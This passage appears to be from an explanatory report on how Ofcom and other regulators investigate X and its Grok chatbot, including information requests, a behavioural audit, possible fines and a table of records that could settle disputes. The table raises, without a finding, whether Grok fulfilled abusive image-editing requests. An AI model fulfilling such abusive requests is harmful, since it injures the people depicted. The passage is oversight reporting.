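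During its investigation of X, Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography that X was supposed to hide from them, and X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

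Ofcom has combined demands for records with its own tests. In January it began sending X legally binding requests for information (Ofcom, 2026). In February it announced a "behavioural audit", in which its researchers would examine X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controls, according to Digital Policy Alert. Journalists can run similar tests, but they cannot compare the results with the company's internal records.

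Several disputes about Grok depend on such records:

| Question | Record that could answer it | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Did X assess the image-editing features before releasing them? | Dated risk assessments and release approvals | The Commission and Ofcom |
| Did Grok fulfil the same share of abusive requests before Christmas as after? | Logs of requests, refusals and finished images | The Commission and Ofcom, for Grok on X |
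| Did warnings reach anyone who could act on them? | Messages between X's safety teams, xAI and executives | Regulators within the scope of their cases, courts and French prosecutors |
| What data did xAI use to develop Grok? | Training records | Data protection authorities and courts |

No single body can easily collect all the relevant evidence. Ofcom has asked xAI about the risks of the company's standalone chatbot, but Ofcom's investigation covers only X. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, is separately investigating both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok and whether it had appropriate safeguards.

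A regulator that obtains the records may still keep most of them confidential, so the public depends on how much it chooses to publish. The Canadian privacy commissioner's report is the best example so far of a regulator publishing what it found. The report is how outsiders know when the companies say they learned of the abuse.
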